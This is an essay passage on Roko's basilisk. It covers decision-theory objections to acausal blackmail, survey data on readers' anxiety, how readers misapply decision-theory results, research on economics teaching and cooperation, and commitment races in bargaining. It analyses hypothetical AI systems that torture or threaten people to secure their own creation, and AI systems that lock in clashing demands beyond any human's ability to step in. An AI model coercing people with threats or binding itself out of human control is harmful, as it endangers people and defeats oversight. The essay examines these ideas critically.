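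Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, recounts an exchange from the original discussion. Another user objected that threats of torture would lead a mob to storm the institute that hoped to build the AI, rather than bring it donations. Roko agreed, saying he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that would not let an AI threaten the people trying to reduce existential risk.

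Many retellings reversed Roko's argument, presenting it as a reason to help build the AI. Bensinger quotes an earlier RationalWiki introduction, which called the basilisk an argument used to get people to accept certain ideas about AI or even donate money to them. Business Insider said the moral was to help the robots. Bensinger objects that none of these accounts names anyone who used the argument to raise money. He thinks their writers confused "if we build this AI, it will punish us" with "this AI will punish us, so we must help to build it". Someone who makes the first claim may be arguing against building the AI.

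The retellings have some basis in Roko's post, which also offered donors a way to escape punishment. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor could therefore buy a lottery ticket and commit to giving any winnings to AI research. Some version of her would win and pay, which Roko thought would satisfy the AI. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". He seems to have taken the threat seriously and also used it as a reason to change the design.

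### Punishing the past gains nothing

The most obvious objection is to premise 7, that the AI will keep to its policy after the fact. By the time the AI exists, the donors have already made their choices, and torturing them would use up resources without causing it to be created any sooner. The AI would therefore have no reason to carry out the punishment.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) will find this objection decisive. Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the same answer if the AI already knows who donated, because punishing those who didn't would then give it no evidence about anything it still hoped for. CDT allows an agent to bind itself to carry out threats, but only to influence people who have not yet predicted what it will do. An AI that follows CDT could therefore have a reason to commit itself to punishing future offenders, but not to punish people for what they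 did before it existed.

The objection assumes that an act is worthwhile only for what it causes, so it fails within the logical decision theories. Yudkowsky pointed this out in a 2014 Reddit discussion of the basilisk. Anyone who thinks that two rational agents can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma must reject that assumption. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem because of logical decision theory therefore need some other reason to dismiss the basilisk.

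### Nobody can predict the AI well enough

Alice has Bob's exact source code, but no one has the code of a superintelligent AI that may never exist. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he could tell, nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way, even if they tried. This lack of knowledge removes premise 4, that some people's choices depend on what the AI will really do. RationalWiki compares a human predicting a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human.

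This objection holds within the logical theories because it concerns the link they rely on. A frightened reader's picture of the AI comes from a forum post and her own imagination, so it would be just as cruel if the real AI turned out to be merciful. She is in the position of the Alice who pays out of fear, and she gives the AI no reason to punish anyone.

In the terms of Newcomb's problem, the human is the predictor here and the AI is the player. The AI's decision can't have influenced the human unless she understood the AI, however well it understands her. Worried readers sometimes reverse these roles by replying that a superintelligence could work out their thoughts in perfect detail.

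The reply is stronger if the AI gains a great deal from earlier donations and loses almost nothing by punishing. In the formula above, if G is a million times K, a very small difference between p₁ and p₀ is enough to make punishing worthwhile. But the difference still has to favour punishment. Someone who claims that rough guesses about a future AI track its real conduct, even slightly, would need to explain how.

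### The AI would prefer to bluff

A second reason to doubt premise 7, that the AI would follow through, is that a blackmailer does best if his victim believes the threat and he never has to carry it out. Yudkowsky compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player convinces the other that she will cooperate, and then defects. An AI that could influence the past would like people to fear it, but it would rather not spend resources on torturing them.

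The objection doesn't depend on CDT. Even an AI that follows a logical decision theory has a motive to punish only if its victims can distinguish an AI that would carry out the threat from one that only wants them to believe it would. Two AI systems that knew each other very well and both wanted to cooperate might establish this kind of trust. A human victim probably couldn't, and she has no reason to try, since succeeding would only make her easier to blackmail.

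### A victim who refuses gives no motive

Yudkowsky's first response to Roko in 2010 included another objection, that people should accept every mutually beneficial acausal bargain but ignore all acausal blackmail. If someone would refuse no matter what she foresaw, premise 5 is false of her, and an AI that knows this has no more reason to threaten her than an ordinary blackmailer has to threaten someone who will never give in.

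A follower of CDT can't use the argument if she is in Alice's position, because her payment comes before Bob's decision and causes him to be lenient. If she has read his code and knows that he will punish her otherwise, she should pay, unless she bound herself earlier to refuse. So CDT protects Alice if Bob follows it, but she is vulnerable if only she does. The press often claims the opposite, that only people who accept timeless decision theory have anything to fear.

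Refusing also protects an individual only if the AI distinguishes between people. If it adopted one policy for everybody who had heard of it, a single refusal would hardly affect whether the policy was worthwhile, just as one family's refusal to pay a ransom hardly affects whether kidnapping is worthwhile. RationalWiki argues that this can't happen with simulations, because an accurate copy of a person would show that she refuses, and punishing an inaccurate copy would be punishing somebody else. But a copy could be wrong about this one trait and still resemble her enough that she would care about its suffering.

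### Other agents could demand the opposite

The argument doesn't explain why people should worry about this AI rather than another. *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* (2020) lists rivals, including one that tortures anyone who helped to create Roko's version and another that tortures people for not creating it but also farms sweet potatoes. Someone who obeys one may defy another. This removes premise 6, that no other agent gives people an equally strong reason to do the opposite. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the original discussion.

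The objection from rival AIs applies under every decision theory because it is about probabilities. But the threats cancel out only if the rivals are about as likely as the original and would punish as severely. A defender of the basilisk could say that an AI that punishes the people who built it is less likely to be built than one that punishes those who didn't, because anyone who foresaw the first kind would avoid building it. The objection does show that people deciding whether to obey one imagined AI shouldn't assume it is the only threat. It is weaker than the objection that nobody can predict the AI, which applies to the rivals too.

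### Would a benevolent AI do it?

Yudkowsky also rejected premise 2, that the AI would accept harming a few people to save many in this way. He thought there was about zero chance that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it, and said that if he had expected a design to do so, he would have built a different one. People generally abhor torture and blackmail, so an AI acting on humanity's considered values would presumably avoid them too. Roko's argument works only if those values turn out to be harshly utilitarian.

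*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* tries to save the argument without CEV. The AI it describes maximises something that depends on the AI's own existence, so it has no scruples to overcome. This avoids the objection about benevolence, but the argument no longer gives anyone a reason to reject CEV, as Roko intended it to. The revised AI would also still need victims who could predict it and a reason to follow through on its threat.

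Premise 3, about simulations, is also open to objection. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), the writer says he doesn't regard a future copy of himself as himself, so threats against it wouldn't move him. A reader of that post argued that if the AI can recreate dead people accurately, it can also give them good lives, so the deaths that made it want to exist sooner were not final. If it can't recreate them, it can't punish them. This argument doesn't cover people who are still alive when the AI arrives, or the possibility that the AI could recreate only some of the dead.

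### What nobody has proved

These objections make the original argument very unlikely to work, but nobody has proved that all logical decision theories resist acausal blackmail. Nor has anybody shown formally that any of them gives in to it, or identified the circumstances in which one would. Yudkowsky has said that under his theories, rational agents should ignore such threats. In 2010 he called this obvious, but admitted that a proof would have to wait for a better version of TDT.

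The problem is difficult partly because promises and threats rely on the same ability. If an agent can act against her own interests to keep a promise after she has received the benefit, she can also do so to carry out a threat after it has failed. A satisfactory theory would let agents use this ability to trade but give them no reason to use it for extortion, and no one has defined such an equilibrium precisely. If agents who follow UDT could be blackmailed, that would be evidence against UDT as an account of rational choice, and its supporters would look for a better one.

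Yudkowsky also said that he knew of further obstacles to the basilisk but was keeping them private, in case his published reasoning had a flaw that someone could repair. Outsiders therefore can't evaluate these obstacles. He didn't think Roko's version worked, but he worried that some variant might, which was one of his reasons for deleting the post and banning the topic.

### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers even if they doubt that God exists, because the sacrifice is finite and the possible reward or punishment is infinite. The basilisk has a similar structure. Someone who gave each of the seven premises an independent 50% chance of being true would put the chance that all seven are true at 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. They might still find 0.8% too high when the penalty is torture. The anthropologist Beth Singler compares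 the two arguments in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) and treats the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, meaning a secular commitment that takes a religious form.

The standard reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish people for believing out of self-interest. Roko accepted in 2020 that his argument has the same weakness. In other ways, the basilisk is easier to escape than Pascal's God. Its punishment is finite, and it threatens only people who know about it. It also has no motive to punish someone whom its threat could never have influenced, whereas Pascal's God would judge unbelievers either way.

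Neither argument provides a way to estimate the probability involved. In a later forum discussion, a worried reader thought there was more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that responding to the basilisk would make a significant difference. Someone trying to reassure him suggested 1 in 10 billion. Neither person had any data, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### Evidence of distress

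The basilisk can frighten people even if the argument is unsound. In his post, Roko mentioned a person at the Singularity Institute, the organisation that hoped to build a friendly AI, who had worried about such punishment so much that they had nightmares, and who has remained anonymous. When Yudkowsky deleted the post, he wrote that it had caused psychological damage to at least some readers, but he gave no number or details. A few months later, Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across any of these ideas, and put the probability of the harm he feared at around 1 in 500.

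RationalWiki says it wrote its article because distressed Less Wrong readers had emailed its editors for help. It doesn't say how many. It reports that some people stayed anxious even though they thought the idea was silly, which suggests a good rebuttal may not be enough to calm them. In a comment on *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder wrote that the basilisk didn't trouble him, but that he had spent huge amounts of time worrying about things just as unlikely. He could imagine it badly harming someone who already took the related ideas seriously.

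Others think the reaction was much smaller than its reputation suggests. Bensinger says that commenters on Less Wrong promptly rejected Roko's argument, and he criticises a 2014 article in Slate for calling the forum's users "freaked out" without establishing how many of them believed the argument. Gwern, a longtime user, reported that only a few seemed to take it very seriously. RationalWiki says that some of the original commenters complained that reading the post had put them in greater danger. Both accounts could be right, since a few commenters could have been frightened even if most rejected the argument.

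The best numbers come from a 2016 survey of Less Wrong readers and related communities, in which about 1,600 people answered whether they had ever felt any anxiety over the basilisk. According to the results reproduced on RationalWiki, 9% said yes, 12% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 79% said no. Asked about their longest spell of worry, 6% said it had lasted a day or more. Thirteen people, less than 1%, chose a month or more, and four of them said years. Such anxiety was more common among autistic respondents, and much more common among those with anxiety disorders or OCD.

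In the same survey, 5% of those who answered called Roko's argument correct. Another 23% thought it was correct but said its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. Eight of the 75 people who called it correct also said they didn't know what the basilisk was, so some of these answers are unreliable.

The figures on worry are not very reliable either. Only 47% said they had never spent any time worrying about the basilisk, although 79% said they had never felt anxious about it. Some respondents probably counted a minute's thought as worry. The respondents had also chosen to take part, and people whom the idea had driven away from the community were less likely to see the survey. A single survey also cannot show whether the basilisk caused the anxiety or whether the people who worried about it were already anxious.

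Clinicians do not seem to have published any study of people distressed by the basilisk. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, defines its subject as fear and stress from not understanding or controlling what AI might do. That definition covers worries about privacy, unpredictable machines and human survival, so the review can't show how often people fear punishment by a future AI. RationalWiki advises readers who can't stop feeling this fear to see a therapist, since therapists regularly treat anxieties that patients themselves consider unreasonable.

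## How readers turn a valid result into a harmful rule

People can misuse a theory without wanting to hurt anyone. Someone might read that rational agents refuse threats, find the argument convincing, and apply it in situations where it doesn't hold. This sincere use of an idea outside the conditions it depends on is called confused uptake. It is the typical form of an ideological hazard.

### The conclusion travels without its conditions

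The conclusion "It is rational to defect in a prisoner's dilemma" is easier to remember than its conditions, which are that the players meet only once, neither can reward or punish the other later, and their choices are unconnected. A student who remembers only the conclusion may apply it to her flatmate, even though they see each other every day and the first condition therefore fails.

Suppose two flatmates each get $2 in a week when both clean and $1 in a week when neither does. If only one cleans, she gets nothing and the other gets $3. After each week, they live together for another with probability *d*, and each will stop cleaning for good once the other shirks. Cleaning every week is then worth 2 / (1 − *d*) in total, while shirking from the start is worth 3 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Cleaning is better whenever *d* is above one half. If *d* is 0.9, cleaning is worth $20 and shirking is worth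 $12.

A reader of the logical decision theories can make the opposite mistake. She remembers that rational agents cooperate but forgets that the example involved a twin, so she cooperates with a stranger whose reasoning is unrelated to hers.

Readers can just as easily forget the conditions under which "never give in to threats" is sound. An employer tells a worker that he will dismiss her if she is late again. She hears a threat and refuses, on principle, to hurry. Because he would dismiss anyone who kept arriving late and loses little by doing so, her policy does not deter him, and she loses her job.

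### The reader is not the agent in the example

Agents in decision theory know what is at stake, calculate without error and stick to their policies. But a person may adopt such an agent's policy and then fail to keep it, which can be worse than never adopting it.

In the earlier example, someone receives a threat every two years and loses $1,000 each time she complies and $10,000 on average each time she refuses. She resolves to refuse, but under pressure she gives in seven times out of ten, so blackmailers have no reason to threaten her less often. Each threat costs her 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,700, or $1,850 a year. Always complying would have cost her $500 a year, as would refusing reliably enough to cut the threats tenfold.

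People also overrate their understanding of the theory they are applying. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to troubled groups around the rationalist community, the movement that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing on how to think better. One such group, Leverage Research, had a theory of how a person's goals and beliefs fit together, but it was too simple to support decisions such as whether to end a relationship. Members practised "belief reporting", in which they firmly intended to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. Someone who reported that they didn't love their partner might leave them, when they had only been annoyed that day.

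Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher Brennan interviewed, thinks rationalists often see correctly that society is wrong about something and conclude that they should work it out themselves, which some can't do well. Others notice their limits and look for somebody wiser to follow. These followers then act on reasoning they have never checked, and they have already stopped listening to the usual experts who might have corrected it.

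### Small doubts add up

Suppose a reader reaches a drastic conclusion in ten steps, and each step is 96% likely to hold if the earlier ones do. The chance that all ten hold is 0.96¹⁰, or 66%. With twenty such steps it is 44%, so at least one step is probably wrong, even though none looked doubtful. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will approve them all, and may end up as confident in the conclusion as she was in each step.

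| Chance that each step holds | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 96% | 82% | 66% | 44% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The last row matters because people tend to be overconfident. If she thinks each step is 96% likely to be correct but the true figure is 90%, her twenty-step argument has about one chance in eight of being sound.

The difference is largest when the act would do harm if the argument were wrong. Acting is worthwhile on average only if the harm is less than *p* / (1 − *p*) times the benefit, where *p* is the chance that the argument is right. She could accept a harm of almost 24 times the benefit if that chance were 96%, but less than 0.8 times the benefit if it were 44%.

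Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps can also make the argument look weaker than it is. When several steps rest on the same assumption, a reader should count doubt about it only once. A conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails. Mathematicians can trust very long proofs because each step is close to certain and other people check them.

Brennan advises people to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable or that one cause outweighs everything else. Discounting alone may not be enough in the second case. A reader who thinks an act might prevent human extinction can multiply a 1% chance of success by billions of lives and still conclude that almost any harm is justified. Brennan therefore suggests that the community discuss "ethical injunctions", which rule out certain acts,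 such as murder, however good the argument for them seems.

### A new argument defeats an old restraint

Phil Goetz's *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009) begins with A. J. Jacobs, a writer who spent a year trying to follow every commandment in the Bible. Jacobs found many of them impossible, illegal or embarrassing to follow, yet this hardly seemed to bother the many Americans who call the Bible the word of God. Goetz argues that people who grow up with a religion learn from those around them which parts they may ignore, and that new converts haven't learned this. He remembers missionaries laughing about converts who took the Bible literally and so refused to let women teach them or expected God to cure their diseases.

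Goetz argues that every culture contains dangerous ideas, along with blind spots that stop people from acting on them. The blind spots are often illogical, so someone who learns to reason more consistently may lose them and keep the dangerous ideas. For example, a reader might already believe that she should never reward bullying. After learning to treat her choices as policies, she decides that letting a friend have his way over a small matter is an inconsistency she ought to correct. She had no theory to justify letting small things go, but the habit had kept her friendships going.

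His evidence for this mechanism is thin. He cites a 2005 study of 75 Muslim terrorists, of whom more than half had attended a Western college and only 9% a madrassa, and suggests that they had learned in the West to follow beliefs to their logical conclusions. But people planning an attack on a Western country have good reason to choose attackers who have lived in one. An early commenter also explained the zeal of converts differently, suggesting that changing religion takes zeal in the first place.

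Blind spots can also protect injustice. Goetz's example is that Americans long believed all people are equal without freeing slaves or letting women vote. People who took that belief to its logical conclusion were right to do so. Goetz has no reliable way to tell a useful blind spot from a harmful one. He suggests treating disgust at a conclusion as a warning and being careful about departing from what everyone else does, though he thinks most people are already too careful about departing from it.

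*Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017) gives a more schematic version of the argument. Someone who already believes P becomes convinced that P implies Q and feels bound to accept Q, although P may have been a bad idea from the start. She could instead take the implication as a reason to doubt P. MacAskill does this with the Bomb case when he accepts that FDT implies the agent should burn and concludes that FDT is wrong.

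Rationalists value "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even if that breaks the rules. Brennan considers the combination dangerous because people know from experience how normal actions turn out, while the success of a new one depends on the theory being right. Brennan blames this combination in part for the violence of the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths. In Brennan's view, the Zizians believed that one should always escalate when threatened.

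### Fear and guilt bring the reader back

Most bad arguments do little damage because people lose interest in them. An argument that frightens the reader or makes her feel guilty is harder to stop thinking about. Someone who fears the basilisk may look for a refutation, feel better for an evening, and then think of a version that the refutation doesn't cover. She has spent more time on the idea and knows more variants of it, but has no better evidence that any of them is true.

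Guilt works in a similar way when the stakes seem enormous. Many rationalists expect advanced AI to cause human extinction unless people make heroic efforts to prevent it, but many people lack the skills for AI policy or safety research. Brennan writes that someone who thinks her depression or procrastination keeps her from helping will do anything to fix it. In some groups, this led to tense conversations about members' psychology that lasted up to ten hours. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said that giving every action great meaning is empowering but can also make people obsess over whether they are bad.

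The same belief can also do someone good. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined an early rationalist group house. He told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He did learn, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to charity. Brennan thinks he fared better because the people around him helped him turn his idealism into practical skills.

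### The cost of ignoring good arguments

A reader could avoid all these mistakes by never letting an argument change what she does. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a limited version of this habit in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that historians had the ancient world badly wrong, and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, until the replies to them convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, whose theories were equally persuasive but couldn't all be true. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors.

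Alexander justifies this with probabilities. Suppose a surprising theory has a 1% chance of being true before the reader hears the case for it, and a true theory would convince her 90% of the time. If false theories convince her just as often, being convinced is no evidence that the theory is true, and the chance stays at 1%. If they convince her only 10% of the time, being convinced raises the chance to about 8%. The habit therefore makes sense in fields where she can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Alexander trusts his own judgement on most other subjects, but he thinks nearly everyone is nearly always better off not taking ideas seriously.

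He accepts that this has a drawback. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or fall for quack medicine, but he thinks only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Brennan credits rationalists with being right about COVID-19 while many others still said that masks didn't work, and with warning early about the risks of AI.

Trusting respectable opinion isn't always safe either. A law student who commented on Alexander's essay had been researching compulsory sterilisation in the United States and found the historical arguments for it very convincing. They were also the respectable view, and only one justice dissented when the Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*. Medicine has a partial solution. Doctors can find a new study interesting and still wait for further trials and reviews before changing a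 treatment. A reader of decision theory can likewise accept an argument in discussion and put off acting on it until people who disagree with her have looked for mistakes in it.

### Does studying economics make people less cooperative?

This assumes that learning a theory can change what people do, but unusual people may instead seek out unusual theories. Brennan argued in an earlier essay that rationalist communities attract people who distrust authority and enjoy knowing things others don't. Such people are drawn to stigmatised knowledge, meaning ideas that respectable institutions reject, whether or not they are correct. Researchers have studied for decades whether economics students, who learn a model in which everyone is self-interested, are changed by the theory or were already inclined towards it.

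The best-known experiment is in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993). Each of 267 students played a prisoner's dilemma once with each of two others, for real money and with the same payoffs as the flatmates above. Economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. Men defected more often than women, but after allowing for sex, year of study and the rules of the game, economics majors were still about 17 percentage points more likely to defect.

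The gap in defection rates between economics majors and other students almost disappeared when students could promise each other beforehand to cooperate, although nobody could enforce the promises. Without promises, economics majors defected 71.8% of the time and others 47.3%. With promises, most students in both groups cooperated, and the rates were 28.6% and 25.9%.

Frank and colleagues also looked for signs that the teaching itself was responsible. In the games without promises, students of other subjects defected less in their later years at university (40.2%) than in their earlier ones (53.7%). The rates for economics majors were much closer, at 70.0% in later years and 73.7% in earlier ones. But the study compared different students at each stage rather than following the same people over time. A separate survey asked students about returning lost money and reporting a billing error.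 Over one semester, answers became less honest more often in an economics class that stressed game theory than in another economics class or an astronomy class. The researchers called their evidence that the teaching had an effect clearly weaker than their evidence that economics students differed from others.

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, objected that games and surveys may measure candour or classroom habits instead of real conduct. They left 64 stamped, addressed envelopes, each containing $10 in cash, in university classrooms. Students returned 18 of the 32 left in economics classes and 10 of the 32 left in other classes. With so few envelopes, the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the design can't separate the effect of teaching from differences in who takes economics. They also repeated the honesty survey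 and found no consistent change over the semester.

In their reply, *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* (1996), Frank and colleagues conceded that the field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous. They relied instead on an indirect effect, in which economics training encourages students to think that people are selfish, so they expect others to defect, and people who expect defection nearly always defect themselves. In the 1993 study, 30 of 31 economics students and 36 of 41 others said they would defect against someone they knew would defect. This is a norm hazard in Bostrom's sense, and it can operate even if the lessons don't make the students themselves less generous. But when students were told that their partner would certainly cooperate, and so had no need to guess, 58% of economics students said they would defect, compared with 34% of other students.

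A much larger study supported selection. The University of Zurich asks its students every semester whether they want to give a few francs to two funds for students in need. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, analysed 96,783 of these decisions by 28,586 students. Economics students gave in 61.8% of cases and others in 68.7%, but the gap already existed at first registration, before any lectures, and did not clearly widen as they continued their studies. It came mainly from business students. Those who specialised in economics proper gave about as often as the average student.

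For *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024) had 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst play games for real money at the start and end of one semester, as Girardi (2024) explains in an article about the study. Some were taking intermediate microeconomics, and the rest were taking nutrition. The economics students began slightly less generous, but the two groups changed by similar amounts. One semester may be too short to show an effect, and students at the intermediate level had probably studied some economics already.

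The comparison group is essential, because students' generosity can change whatever they study. *The evolution of preferences and charitable giving* (Eckel, Sinha and Wilson, 2023) followed 198 students at Rice University from before they arrived until a year after most of them would have graduated. When asked to divide $20 with another student, they gave away an average of $8.44 in 2016 and $6.20 in 2021. A researcher who had followed only economics students over those years might have mistakenly attributed such a decline to their lectures.

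Short lessons sometimes have clearer effects than whole degrees. Conversable Economist's *Maybe studying economics does not make you selfish* (2024) quotes a review that describes an experiment by Ifcher and Zarghamee. People who read that everyone is self-interested and tries to maximise their payments then played games more selfishly than people who read something unrelated. Bauman and Rose found that economics courses reduced donations only among students majoring in other subjects. This may be because the economics majors had already made up their minds.

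The closest parallel to a reader acting on decision theory is an experiment by Blais and Young, which Frey and Meier describe. Students in Canada heard a 10- to 12-minute introduction to a model of voting as a rational choice, in which one vote is so unlikely to decide an election that voting is rarely worth the trouble. The introduction lowered their turnout in a national election by 7 percentage points, though most of them acted as they would have without it.

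### Ethics professors and students who read about meat

Research on ethics professors suggests that studying a theory of right action does not reliably change conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about conduct such as voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against records. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than the other groups on any issue. For example, 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of professors outside philosophy, a difference that could be due to chance.

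A controlled trial with students did find an effect. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a video, and had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

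This is good evidence that philosophy can affect behaviour, because the researchers assigned the topics and used receipts rather than students' own reports. But the receipts cover only what students bought on campus, and the trial doesn't show whether the article, the video or the discussion caused the change. The students also gave up very little, since someone who skips a burger can have one the next day.

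### Why these studies can't settle the question of extreme acts

The studies measure average behavior in small decisions, such as keeping a few dollars or staying at home on election day. Violence and ruinous self-sacrifice are rare, have serious consequences, and require people to override much stronger restraints. If an idea led one reader in 10,000 to do something terrible, researchers would need to follow about 30,000 readers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Girardi and colleagues tested 207 students, so an effect of that size would not have shown up even if they had been looking for it.

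A tiny average effect can also come with a larger change in the number of people at the extreme. Suppose that readiness to commit a terrible act follows a bell curve, and that only the top one in 10,000 people would do it. An idea that moved everyone toward the act by a tenth of a standard deviation would hardly show in most of these studies, but it would raise the number who would do it by almost half. Nobody knows whether readiness for extreme acts follows a bell curve, or whether decision theory moves everyone in the same direction.

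Accounts of known cases have the opposite weakness, because they start with the people who came to harm. Most of Brennan's interviewees believed that ideas, more than isolation or manipulation, were the core of what went wrong in their groups. But they were explaining events afterwards, and ten interviews can't show how many people held similar beliefs and lived normally. One of the ten suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, and that people pay more attention to a murder when it has a philosophical justification. Testing that would require comparing rates of violence and breakdown among rationalists with those among similar people outside the community.

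## How the same ideas are used to pressure other people

A reader may understand a result in decision theory well and use it against someone else. This is adversarial uptake, the deliberate use of an idea to gain power over other people, frighten them or discredit them. For example, a woman might announce that she has "precommitted" never to clean, so her flatmate had better do it. Unlike someone who stops cleaning because she has forgotten the conditions of a theorem, she is misusing the idea on purpose. The tactic works if her flatmate believes her and can't stand the mess.

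### Winning by being unable to yield

The game of chicken shows why. Suppose the drivers score as follows:

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver swerves | 0 | −1 |
| Driver goes straight | 1 | −100 |

Let *q* be the chance that the opponent goes straight. Swerving then scores −*q* on average, and going straight scores (1 − *q*) − 100*q*. Going straight is better only if *q* is below 1%. A driver therefore wins if he can convince his opponent that his chance of going straight is above 1%, provided she does this calculation and acts on it. Bostrom's blindfolded driver does this by limiting what he knows. Another driver might throw his steering wheel out of the window. Neither trick works on an opponent who isn't looking, and if both drivers use such a trick at once, they crash.

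Negotiators get a similar effect by removing their own ways to back down or by making public promises that would be humiliating to break. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) models two players who divide a surplus. Each can stay flexible or make a sacrifice to commit to a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and incompatible commitments leave both with nothing. If they play only once, a player who commits at all demands the entire surplus in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own). This is because committing to a modest share also requires a sacrifice but gains less.

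### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what can happen when everybody sees this advantage. His agents choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. A race between two of them goes like this:

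1. Each will yield to any commitment of the other's that she already knows about.
2. Each therefore gains by committing first and letting the other find out.
3. Each loses by finding out about the other's commitment before making her own, so she has a reason not to look.
4. Thinking for longer would help her choose a wiser commitment, but it might also reveal what the other is going to do. She commits early, knowing little.
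5. If both commit in ignorance of each other, their commitments may clash, and neither can back down.

"First" here refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order.

The clash can happen even when neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely but use slightly different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other's honest request as bullying, and they go to war. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives a simpler case. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource, for a total of 120%, and neither can check what the other has done until it is too late.

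Derek Parfit described a one-sided version in 1984. Two people share an island, and each can see the other's character. One makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, then forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The slave can escape by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, since threatening her would then be pointless. This works until the master has a lapse of memory and repeats his old threat over a coconut. She ignores it, and he blows them both up. Parfit thought she was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to ignore the final threat.

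People seldom end up in a race to commit first, because they find it hard to bind themselves and they usually have to deal with each other again. A child who hands over his lunch money invites more bullying, so even a selfish child may refuse. Kokotajlo had a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it. He once resolved to follow an updateless theory from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything at the time.

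Kokotajlo also describes a board game in which a friend announced a commitment to make him lose if he made a certain move. Among rationalist players this is normal and fun, but Kokotajlo suspects that most people would call it unsportsmanlike, or outright bullying. In a dispute over rent or a divorce settlement, the same statement would be a threat phrased in technical language.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that better tools for keeping promises could also make threats more credible. It adds that some commitments are believable only if no human can step in, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to a machine.

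### Passing for a boulder

A follower of FDT steps aside for a falling boulder, so a threatener has a motive to seem as unable to change course as the boulder. For example, a company can send a clerk who has no authority to improve its offer. The clerk can be honest about this, but the company may have arranged it because customers give up when arguing is useless.

The obvious defence is to ask whether somebody designed the obstacle or whether it is natural. The article *Ultimatum game* makes this distinction. It recommends often refusing a robot built to insist on $9 out of $10, because if people gave in to every simple machine, anyone could profit by building one or by making himself behave like one. But nobody should refuse the harvest of a field because the field yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

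This is hard to apply, because a well-disguised obstacle shows no sign that anyone designed it. Someone who suspects a designer behind every obstacle will also end up fighting her bank. A lender who repossesses a house wants his money back, and he would do it even if the prospect of repossession had never made a borrower pay. It helps to ask whether the other party would still act this way if nobody ever gave in. The lender would, but the company might well give its clerk more discretion.

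### An answer to the unfair demand

If always yielding invites bullies and never yielding leads to crashes, a policy in between might do better. Yudkowsky has suggested one for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who follows CDT accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers her $1. A proposer who follows CDT offers $9 if he can foresee that the responder will reject anything less. When both players follow a logical decision theory, the race to be the stubborn one begins again.

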